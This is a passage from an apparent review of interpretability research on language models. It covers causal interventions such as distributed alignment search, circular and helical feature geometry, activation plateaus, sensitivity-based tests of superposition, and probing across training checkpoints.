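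This can happen in many ways in a feedforward block. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on the block's output, and some of them probably correlate with any given feature.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one name as the giver of something. If a text says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that in GPT-2 Small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to attend to the other name. The feedforward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost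 nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a name-position direction in this block, and then in the residual stream just after it.

They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names. A 100% reduction means the two names score equally on average. Above 100%, the incorrect name scores higher on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

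| Part swapped | Share of the gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block, whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feedforward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feedforward block, learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

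The feedforward block behaves like the two-coordinate example. Swapping the activation along one direction removes nearly half the gap, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Most of the one-direction effect also disappears after removing the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 by chance.

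The second check is less exact for the residual stream, because every direction there can be read by at least one later layer. Makelov and colleagues counted part of an activation as "ignored" if none of three important attention heads reads it. They also argue that swaps are generally safer in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have computed at that position must pass through it.

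### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a component along some of them. On this view, such a component is an ordinary property of distributed representations.

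The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same network. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and the direction (−1, 1)/√2 are also valid axes. The source's projections onto them are √2 and −√2, which contribute 1 and −1 to the output and cancel. Described this way, the network has two routes for the feature that normally oppose each other, and the swap along the diagonal changes only one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading, but they consider it implausible that nearly every feedforward block between two communicating components contains such a perfectly balanced pair. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, where training cannot have created a balanced pair.

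Wu and colleagues also give a counterexample to the check that removes the part of a direction the output ignores, using a toy network from the original paper with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Swapping along (0, 0, 1) from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Removing the ignored part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula gives an output of only 1.8, so the check seems to reject a faithful direction.

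This counterexample works only if the vector is not rescaled. A swap along a direction requires a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the calculation shows the opposite. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this toy network. Both give 5 because the output depends on only one direction, and the removal leaves only that direction in either vector. GPT-2's feedforward block outputs 768 numbers, so the check can be informative there.

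Wu and colleagues' objections to the measurements are stronger. The learned direction in the feedforward block changed only 4.2% of the answers, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. The score gap can also exaggerate small effects. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the gap is important even if it cannot reverse the answer alone.

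Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues point out that many directions can produce the one answer a single pair requires, so they recommend learning a direction from many pairs and testing it on new ones. The name experiment already met this standard, since Makelov and colleagues tested its directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

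Both sides therefore support certain controls. Researchers should report how often the answer changes as well as the average shift in scores, and test the direction on new inputs. They should also swap the whole component. If this has no effect but swapping a single direction inside it has a large one, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction. Repeating the search with random weights shows how much the search can achieve without any learned structure.

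### Why the map has to be simple

DAS uses rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, formulates the search with any invertible function that can be learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on this function, the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, they can align any network with any program that solves the same task:

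- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the program's steps.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted function can compute the program's variable itself, even if the network never does. Since every input has its own activation, the function can identify the input and write the variable's value into the first coordinates. After the swap, the inverse function has to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation. The third assumption guarantees that some activation leads to the output the program predicts, so the inverse can map the mixed coordinates to that activation, and the swap succeeds whatever the network normally does.

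Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such functions in practice. They repeated the equality experiment with nonlinear maps (invertible neural networks) instead of rotations. Accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but accuracy with the nonlinear maps was nearly perfect in all three layers. The apparent location of the variable therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

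The results for language models were more extreme. The task was again to name the person who receives something, and the program's variable recorded the order of the names. A nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore allowed the test to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

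Proponents of causal abstraction can defend distributed alignment search (DAS) on two grounds. First, DAS usually uses rotations, which only re-express an activation in a different basis and cannot compute new properties of the input. Second, Geiger and colleagues had already tested DAS on networks with random weights, and in small networks it did no better than chance. It did better when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, so large models still need the random-weight control.

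Sutter and colleagues raise the other defence, generalisation, themselves. Their theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but this map relies on complete information about the network, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a fair objection to the theorem but a weaker one to the experiments, which measured accuracy on held-out examples. Those examples had the same structure as the training data, though, and a test with new sentence patterns would be harder to pass.

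If a linear map succeeds under these controls, that is good evidence that the model uses a linearly stored feature. If no linear map succeeds, the model may still use the feature in a nonlinear format. More flexible maps cannot settle the question unless researchers limit their complexity in some principled way.

### Circles for days and months

Some features need more than one direction but still fit into a small linear subspace. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found that these models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which month comes four months after a given one. To their knowledge, this was the first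 causal evidence for a circular representation of a concept in a language model.

A circle suits this task because the months repeat. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months evenly spaced between them, then moving three months forward is always a quarter turn. On a straight line, most steps would go forward by the same amount, but the step from December to January would have to go back to the start.

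The geometry determines which interventions can work. Swapping only the first coordinate from April into January gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no month. Swapping both coordinates gives April. Adding a fixed steering vector for "three months later" fails because the vector needed depends on the starting month. The difference between April and January is (−1, 1), while the difference between October and July is (1, −1), so a vector that is right for January would push July in the opposite direction from October.

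Circular features contradict the strong linear representation hypothesis (LRH) if we count "month of the year" as one feature, since no single direction represents it. They also don't fit two of the three notions of linearity that Park and colleagues distinguished, because the differences between consecutive months are not parallel and no fixed vector changes every month to the next. They fit the third, because a linear probe with several outputs can still read the month. Neither this nor the other results below affect the weak LRH, which is only the claim that some features have directions.

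A defender of the strong version could instead count each day as a separate feature with its own direction. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) gives this reply some support. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles represent time as continuous, so that points between two days would also have a meaning. The later study found little evidence of this, either in where real activations lie or in how sensitive the model is to changes along the circle, and it interprets the weekdays as seven separate spokes. However, if the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so an intervention on "Monday" would also affect "Tuesday" and "Sunday".

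### Changing angle and norm separately

An activation has a direction and a norm, and ordinary steering usually changes both. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) separated the two in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their months task used all 144 combinations of a starting month and an interval of one to twelve months, and the models answered between 70% and 95% of the questions correctly. They also used similar tasks for days and clock times.

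The first interventions used ordinary differences between class means. Shifting the activation at the starting month's token, or at the interval's token, towards another value changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the activation at the last token towards another answer worked mainly in the last third. This is consistent with the model first processing the question and later forming its answer at the last position. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or token, even if the model uses the feature.

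To change only the angle, Haim and McNamee replaced the activation's direction with the target's average direction and kept the original norm. This still worked on the last token in the late layers, but had little effect when applied to the starting month or interval tokens at any layer. To change only the norm, they rescaled the activation to the target's average norm, which had no clear effect anywhere. They conclude that late layers encode the prediction in the angle, and that the norm carries information largely unrelated to the prediction.

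Much of the result for the norm is predictable from the architecture. The final normalisation step removes any change to the norm made after the last layer, and earlier changes can affect the output only through the activation's size relative to what later blocks add.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the circle of months. The angle they change is the direction of the whole activation in thousands of dimensions, so replacing it overwrites everything else the token's activation contains. This could explain why the intervention failed on the starting month, whose activation may carry other information that later layers depend on. A direct test would rotate the activation only within the plane of the circle, and then change only its distance from the circle's centre.

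### Helices for numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as generalised helices. A simple helix has one coordinate that grows with the number and two that trace a circle. The generalised version has several circles with different periods. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 have the same position, so the position gives the last digit.

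Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the models add numbers with what they call the "Clock" algorithm, which combines angles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is worth 36 degrees. To add 7 and 5, the model would combine 252 and 180 degrees to get 432, which is the same position as 72 degrees, or a last digit of 2. Combining two angles from their coordinates requires multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

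No linear map can compute this from the two positions. The models could use a simpler method, adding along the straight part of the helix, which would need only a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the Clock algorithm is more accurate, and they give preliminary results suggesting that GPT-J would do considerably worse with the straight part alone because that part is noisy. The spacing of the numbers could explain this. If the numbers from 0 to 99 share a line of length 2, neighbours are only 0.02 apart. On a circle with a diameter of 2 and a period of 10, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart, so the same noise causes far fewer errors.

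This is evidence against the strong LRH, because no single direction represents the last digit. It is also evidence that a model can store a feature along a direction but rely mainly on something else. A probe for a number's size would succeed on the straight part of the helix, but this would not show that the model uses that part to add numbers.

### Curved representations of belief

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a feature that varies continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers know the true mean and standard deviation, and can therefore read the model's estimates of both from its output.

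As the mean increased from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a smooth curve. A linear classifier could still distinguish nine different means at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means became less accurate on pairs further along the curve.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to one of 500. The usual method adds half of the difference between the class means for 300 and 700. This moved the output's mean to 500, but made its spread much too large. When they moved the activations along the curve, the mean reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100. If the curve were a half circle, with the activations for 300, 500 and 700 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the usual method would move the activation for 300 to (0,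 0), which is not on the curve.

They also steered with probes. Adding the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again distorted the spread. Changing the probe direction gradually along the range kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

These results contradict the strong LRH for the inferred mean, and the idea that adding a fixed vector changes one concept without changing others. They support the idea that a linear probe can read the concept if it has several outputs. A single direction still approximates a short stretch of the curve reasonably well, which may be why steering with small steps often works for features whose overall shape nobody has examined.

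Sarfati and colleagues describe linear steering as pushing activations off the curved surface that represents normal distributions, but the resulting state may be one the model can reach without steering. An equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, so a broad output halfway between them could represent uncertainty about which is correct. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list, the model's output also broadened before settling on the new distribution. Comparing the steered activations with those recorded just after the switch would show whether the two states are similar. The experiments cover only lists of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether beliefs expressed in ordinary language have the same kind of geometry.

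## Evidence from small perturbations: which directions the model is sensitive to

Steering, erasure and swapping test a direction that a researcher has already linked to a concept. Perturbation studies measure how strongly the later layers respond to small changes in any direction, so they don't require that link. If a model is most sensitive to changes along its feature directions, researchers could find those directions by measuring sensitivity, without any labels.

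### The prediction from superposition

This is expected because features in superposition interfere with each other. When a layer computes new features from readings disturbed by this interference, it also passes on their errors, which can grow from layer to layer. The theoretical network in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes an error-correction circuit, which has to suppress small stray readings and preserve large readings.

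Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and a later layer responds to a feature only when its reading is at least 0.5. Adding a vector of length 1 along an inactive feature's direction raises its reading to 1, so the layer responds. A random vector of the same length changes a typical reading by about 0.016, and the largest change among 100,000 features would be only about 0.07, so the layer does not respond. An even mixture of two feature directions raises each reading by 0.71 per unit of length, so it must be 1.41 times as long as a vector along a single feature to reach the threshold.

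The theory therefore predicts that small perturbations to activations have little effect in most directions, and that a perturbation along a feature has more effect than one of the same size along a random direction or a mixture of features.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

The better established of these predictions is that the model tolerates small disturbances. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the activation at the last token of short texts in an early layer of GPT-2 Small. In their example, the output probabilities barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau around them.

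Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". In a small Qwen2 model, the last layer's activation plateaued near the first prompt's, then jumped and plateaued near the second's. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the activation space contains stable regions that roughly follow differences in meaning. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and later in training. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

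These stable regions are much larger than the flat-sided regions used to define centroids. As an activation crossed a single boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched on or off.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward blocks. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the feedforward outputs constant during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without normalisation gave almost the same curves. This locates the mechanism, but nonlinear blocks could flatten the response for reasons unrelated to interference.

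Plateaus are also weaker around synthetic combinations of SAE columns than around real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found this by replacing the active columns of real activations with others. The difference remained even when they matched how often the columns were active and how much they overlapped.

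### A flaw in the first sensitivity test

Heimersheim and Mendel also tested whether perturbations in some directions leave the plateau sooner than in others. They moved activations either towards another real activation or towards a random one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They used the difference between two real activations as a rough substitute for a feature direction, because it should consist of relatively few features. The output changed sooner when they moved towards a real activation.

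Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with this comparison. The direction from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so moving along it also subtracts the original activation and weakens every feature already present. They instead used y − z, the difference between two unrelated activations. On about two million tokens, directions that subtracted the original activation had larger effects than those that didn't. Without the subtraction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random activations with matching covariance.

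The gap between the two kinds of direction nearly vanished with the better baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the sensitivity result. It isn't obvious how the subtraction created the gap, since both kinds of direction in the first experiment included it. The evidence for plateaus does not depend on the sensitivity result.

The same baseline weakened the case for SAE columns. They all had a larger effect than completely random directions, but so did random differences that follow the natural variation of GPT-2's activations. Whether the columns had a larger effect than these differences depended on the SAE, and columns from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Columns from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, had no larger effect than columns from ordinary SAEs.

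### Rotating the activation

Later experiments mostly rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it, which keeps its length constant. To rotate activation a by an angle α towards a candidate direction, the researcher computes

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where u is the unit vector along the part of the candidate direction that is orthogonal to a. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has a length of 10. The rotation shrinks the original activation by 13%, but it does so equally for every direction at that angle.

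Preliminary experiments used this method on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They compared SAE columns, random differences between activations, and differences of means for three contrasts (English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, male and female). The differences of means broke the plateau at much smaller angles than the random differences did. Most SAE columns behaved like the random differences, whether or not they were active on the input. In Qwen, rotating English activations towards Mandarin began to change the output at about the angle where the later layers began to respond. Mandarin's share of the output tokens peaked at about 80%, near 20 degrees.

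The model is therefore unusually sensitive to perturbations along differences of means, at least for these contrasts. But even a purely linear network, such as the toy network for French, responds more strongly to some directions than to others, so high sensitivity is not evidence of error correction.

### Mixtures of two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model responds less to mixtures of features than to the features themselves. They rotated activations at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so both directions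 could reach it.

They then rotated the activations towards mixtures of the two directions:

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, made orthogonal to each other and to the activation. The mixture is all u₁ at φ = 0°, equal parts u₁ and u₂ at 45°, and all u₂ at 90°.

Their model of the response projects the perturbation onto each feature direction, raises the size of each projection to a power p, and adds the results with a weight for each feature's sensitivity. If the plateau breaks when this sum reaches a fixed level, then

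(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles of the pure directions and α is that of the mixture. Plotting the two quantities in brackets against each other gives a superellipse. It is a circle when p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p increases.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation reduces to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

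If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at the following angles:

| p | Increase in the sine | Breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20.0° |
| 2.3 | 4.6% | 21.0° |
| 2.4 | 5.9% | 21.2° |
| 3 | 12.2% | 22.6° |
| No upper limit | 41.4% | 28.9° |

The last row is the simple threshold from the start of this section, where the mixture had to be 1.41 times as long.

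If p = 2, the model cannot be especially sensitive to more features than it has dimensions, because its response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most one independent sensitivity per dimension. If these sensitivities are all equal, the model is equally sensitive to every direction. If they differ, some mixtures of sensitive features have a larger effect than the least sensitive features. The limit on the number of features does not apply when p is above 2.

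In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender gave a p of 2.40. The fitted curve matches the data well, with measured points 1.2% away from it on average, although the effect is only about 6%. Steering with the mixture of the two directions also had an interpretable effect. After a prompt about meeting someone, rotating towards both poverty and femininity produced a story about a homeless woman.

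### Results across directions and models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the fit for hundreds of pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B. The pairs came from 33 directions, each a difference of means, for 14 concepts such as tense and sentiment, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. They kept only pairs with a cosine below 0.1, because orthogonalizing strongly overlapping directions would change what they represent.

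| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE columns | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for effect (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences between activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

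The random differences are the strictest control. Each is an average of 30 differences between activations, like a difference of means, but the pairs of texts share no concept. So neither averaging nor the natural covariance of the activations explains the higher p for real concepts.

The result for differences of means held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors instead of rotating, changed the layers, measured output probabilities, halved or doubled the threshold, or used Chinese text or code. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. As they turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

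Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a toy network that removes noise from its inputs, which contain 4 to 16 times as many known features as the network has neurons. The true feature directions gave a p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3–2.6, close to the values in language models. They therefore consider 2.3 a likely lower bound for the true features of language models. They may be right, but a model with weaker error correction could give the same value even if its feature directions were estimated perfectly. The toy network's units also cube their signals, which suppresses small inputs by design, so the check validates the measurement but doesn't show that language models work this way.

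A linear network could also produce a p above 2 in this test, though this objection does not come from a published critique. Suppose two directions have equally large effects on the later layer, but the effects point slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.11. They partly cancel in an even mixture, so the mixture needs a sine about 6% larger to have the same effect, as it would if p were 2.4. The method as described mixes the directions with only one choice of signs. Reversing one direction would distinguish the two explanations, because the reversed mixture would break the plateau early in a linear network, whereas error correction should delay the break for both mixtures. It isn't clear why effects should cancel more often for real concepts than for random differences, but the reversed test would be a useful addition.

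### Why SAE columns pass this test

SAE columns looked like random directions in the preliminary experiments but have a p above 2 here because the tests measure different things. The preliminary experiments compared the angles at which different directions broke the plateau. The superellipse fit divides by each direction's own breaking angle, so p depends only on how much more sensitive the model is to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

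Suppose that two SAE columns and two random directions all break the plateau at 35 degrees, so the first test cannot distinguish them. If p is 2.28 for the SAE columns, an even mixture of the two breaks the plateau at about 36.8 degrees. If p is 2 for the random directions, their even mixture still breaks it at 35 degrees. A model can therefore be more sensitive to a direction than to its mixtures without being more sensitive to it than to a random direction.

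The choice of columns also differed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the 33 columns that were most active over 10,000 texts, and only in Gemma. The result supports treating these common columns as candidate features, but provides little evidence about the thousands of rarer ones in the same dictionary.

### Directions optimised for their effect

Researchers can also search directly for directions to which a model is sensitive. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method now known by the initials of its title, MELBO. They add a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer and use gradient ascent to maximise its effect at a later one. In the simplest version, they maximise

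sum over token positions of ‖later activation with θ − later activation without θ‖²

The method needs no labels and can work from a single prompt. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and Mack and Turner usually require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

A vector has little effect if its length R is too small and produces gibberish if R is too large, but for most examples Mack and Turner found a length in between that gave fluent and varied text. Random vectors of that length usually only reworded the model's normal answer. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt in Qwen-1.8B, made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

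This is good evidence that some sensitive directions trigger organised behaviour, because the search looks for any large change rather than a particular skill. It is weak evidence that the model uses these directions without intervention, because in the toy network for French the search would find the coordinate that is always zero on real inputs. One commenter on the post similarly suggested that such vectors may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it currently works.

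The search also favours a high p. It looks for directions at which the response peaks, and the response is lower between two separate peaks, so a mixture of two such directions will tend to have less effect than either. The MELBO result in the table is therefore less informative than the results for differences of means and SAE columns, which researchers had not selected for their effects on later layers.

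Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compute the directions in which an infinitesimal change at one layer has the largest effect at a later layer. This takes much less compute than MELBO. In Qwen3-14B, steering with these directions closely matched MELBO on the scores of the first output token and was slightly weaker in generated text. Much of MELBO's success may therefore come from ordinary linear sensitivity, which does not depend on error correction or a plateau boundary.

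### Changes of direction and changes of length

Rotation experiments don't test any information that the model stores in an activation's length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared rotating activations with rescaling them, moving them equally far in both cases. For example, moving an activation of length 20 by a distance of 5 would mean either changing its length to 15 or 25, or rotating it by about 14 degrees in a random direction.

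They applied these rotations and rescalings at every token position in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M. With a displacement of 1, rotation increased the model's prediction loss by 0.368, 43 times as much as rescaling did. With a displacement of 20, rotation increased the loss only 1.4 times as much as rescaling. Rescaling did more harm than rotation on a test of whether the model prefers verbs that agree with their subjects. With a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

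Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly different roles, but the loss and the agreement test aren't directly comparable. The agreement test only compares two sentences, so damage that makes both less probable can leave the answer unchanged. The result also depends on the model. In TinyLlama, rescaling increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did at small displacements. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains this difference, but the models differ in other ways too.

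These results also limit what we can conclude from plateaus. For an activation vector of length 20, a displacement of 1 is a rotation of about three degrees, and it noticeably damaged Pythia's predictions. GPT-2 tolerated 40 degrees when Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token at one layer. The results most likely differ because Vardhan and Teja disturbed every token, at eight layers. The tolerance seen in plateau experiments may depend on the rest of the computation remaining intact. Vardhan and Teja used only random rotations, so it is unknown whether their results would hold for feature directions.

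### Other causes of robustness

A plateau could exist without superposition. One commenter argued that Heimersheim and Mendel's results should follow if a model behaves correctly and represents features linearly, even if it has no more features than dimensions. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary, but agreed that it need not be the kind that computation in superposition requires. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the plateaus could also reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where natural activations lie.

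In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers pushed neighbouring points together or pulled them apart. Two natural activations usually lay in separate basins, which the layers compress, divided by a barrier, which the layers stretch. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones usually shared one basin.

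The basins also helped to explain steering. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. When steering from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues set the strength separately for each activation to move it to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the basins can be used to choose how far to move each activation.

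Basins could produce a p above 2 with only two features in two dimensions. Suppose one boundary separates English from Chinese, another separates prose from code, and each is perpendicular to its own feature direction. A perturbation along an even mixture of the two directions moves only 71% as far towards either boundary, so it must be 1.41 times as long to reach one. The superellipse becomes a square even though the features are not in superposition. A high p is therefore evidence that a model treats certain directions specially, but it doesn't show why.

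Theorists also disagree about when computation in superposition occurs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over a small network that must compute 100 features with 50 neurons. One analysis found that the usual trained solution mostly exploits a term that mixes the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later trained the network on the fourth power of the errors instead of the square and obtained a solution that does compute in superposition. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that having far fewer dimensions than features is consistent with several mechanisms.

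### From a sensitive direction to a concept

Sensitivity alone does not identify what a direction represents. The superellipse fit measures how far later activations move, not whether they move in a way that matches the direction's label. To claim that the model uses the direction, researchers must also show the corresponding change in the output, which still requires steering or swaps with labelled examples.

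In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible p and found ones that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a p above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

Many sensitive directions can also lead to the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) starts with a MELBO vector that made a model write code, then reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors with similar effects. If each were a separate feature, the model would have over 800 features for roughly one behaviour. It seems more likely that many different perturbations can push the model into the same state. If so, showing that a direction causes a behaviour is not enough to identify it as the model's representation of that behaviour.

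The important directions may also differ between inputs. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. In Qwen3-32B, they corrected 16 of 37 failures by adjusting one attention block's output along the difference between the original and reworded versions of the same question. Random directions corrected none in 148 attempts, and directions from other questions with the same answer letter corrected 10 in 148. But of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of four orderings of the answer options, and none did so in all four.

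Hu and colleagues conclude that the direction that matters depends on the question and the order of the options. Shafran and Geva had also found that the directions that most influence a model's output vary with context. A fixed direction tested on 30 texts can therefore have a consistent average effect without being one of the directions that determine a particular answer.

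## Evidence from training checkpoints: when features become readable and when they become causal

Nearly all the experiments so far used fully trained models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so researchers can run a reading test and an intervention test on each copy and compare the two curves. Suppose a probe separates French text from English from step 1,000 onwards, but adding the French direction makes the model write French only from step 50,000. That 49,000-step gap would suggest that models learn to represent a feature and learn to use it at different times. This conclusion depends on both curves being reliable, and there are already problems with the reading curve.

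### Probe accuracy as a clock

Linear probes reach high accuracy so early in training that their accuracy can't be used to track most later changes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, taken every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of training. The main probe had to distinguish sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy across the model's 16 layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat.

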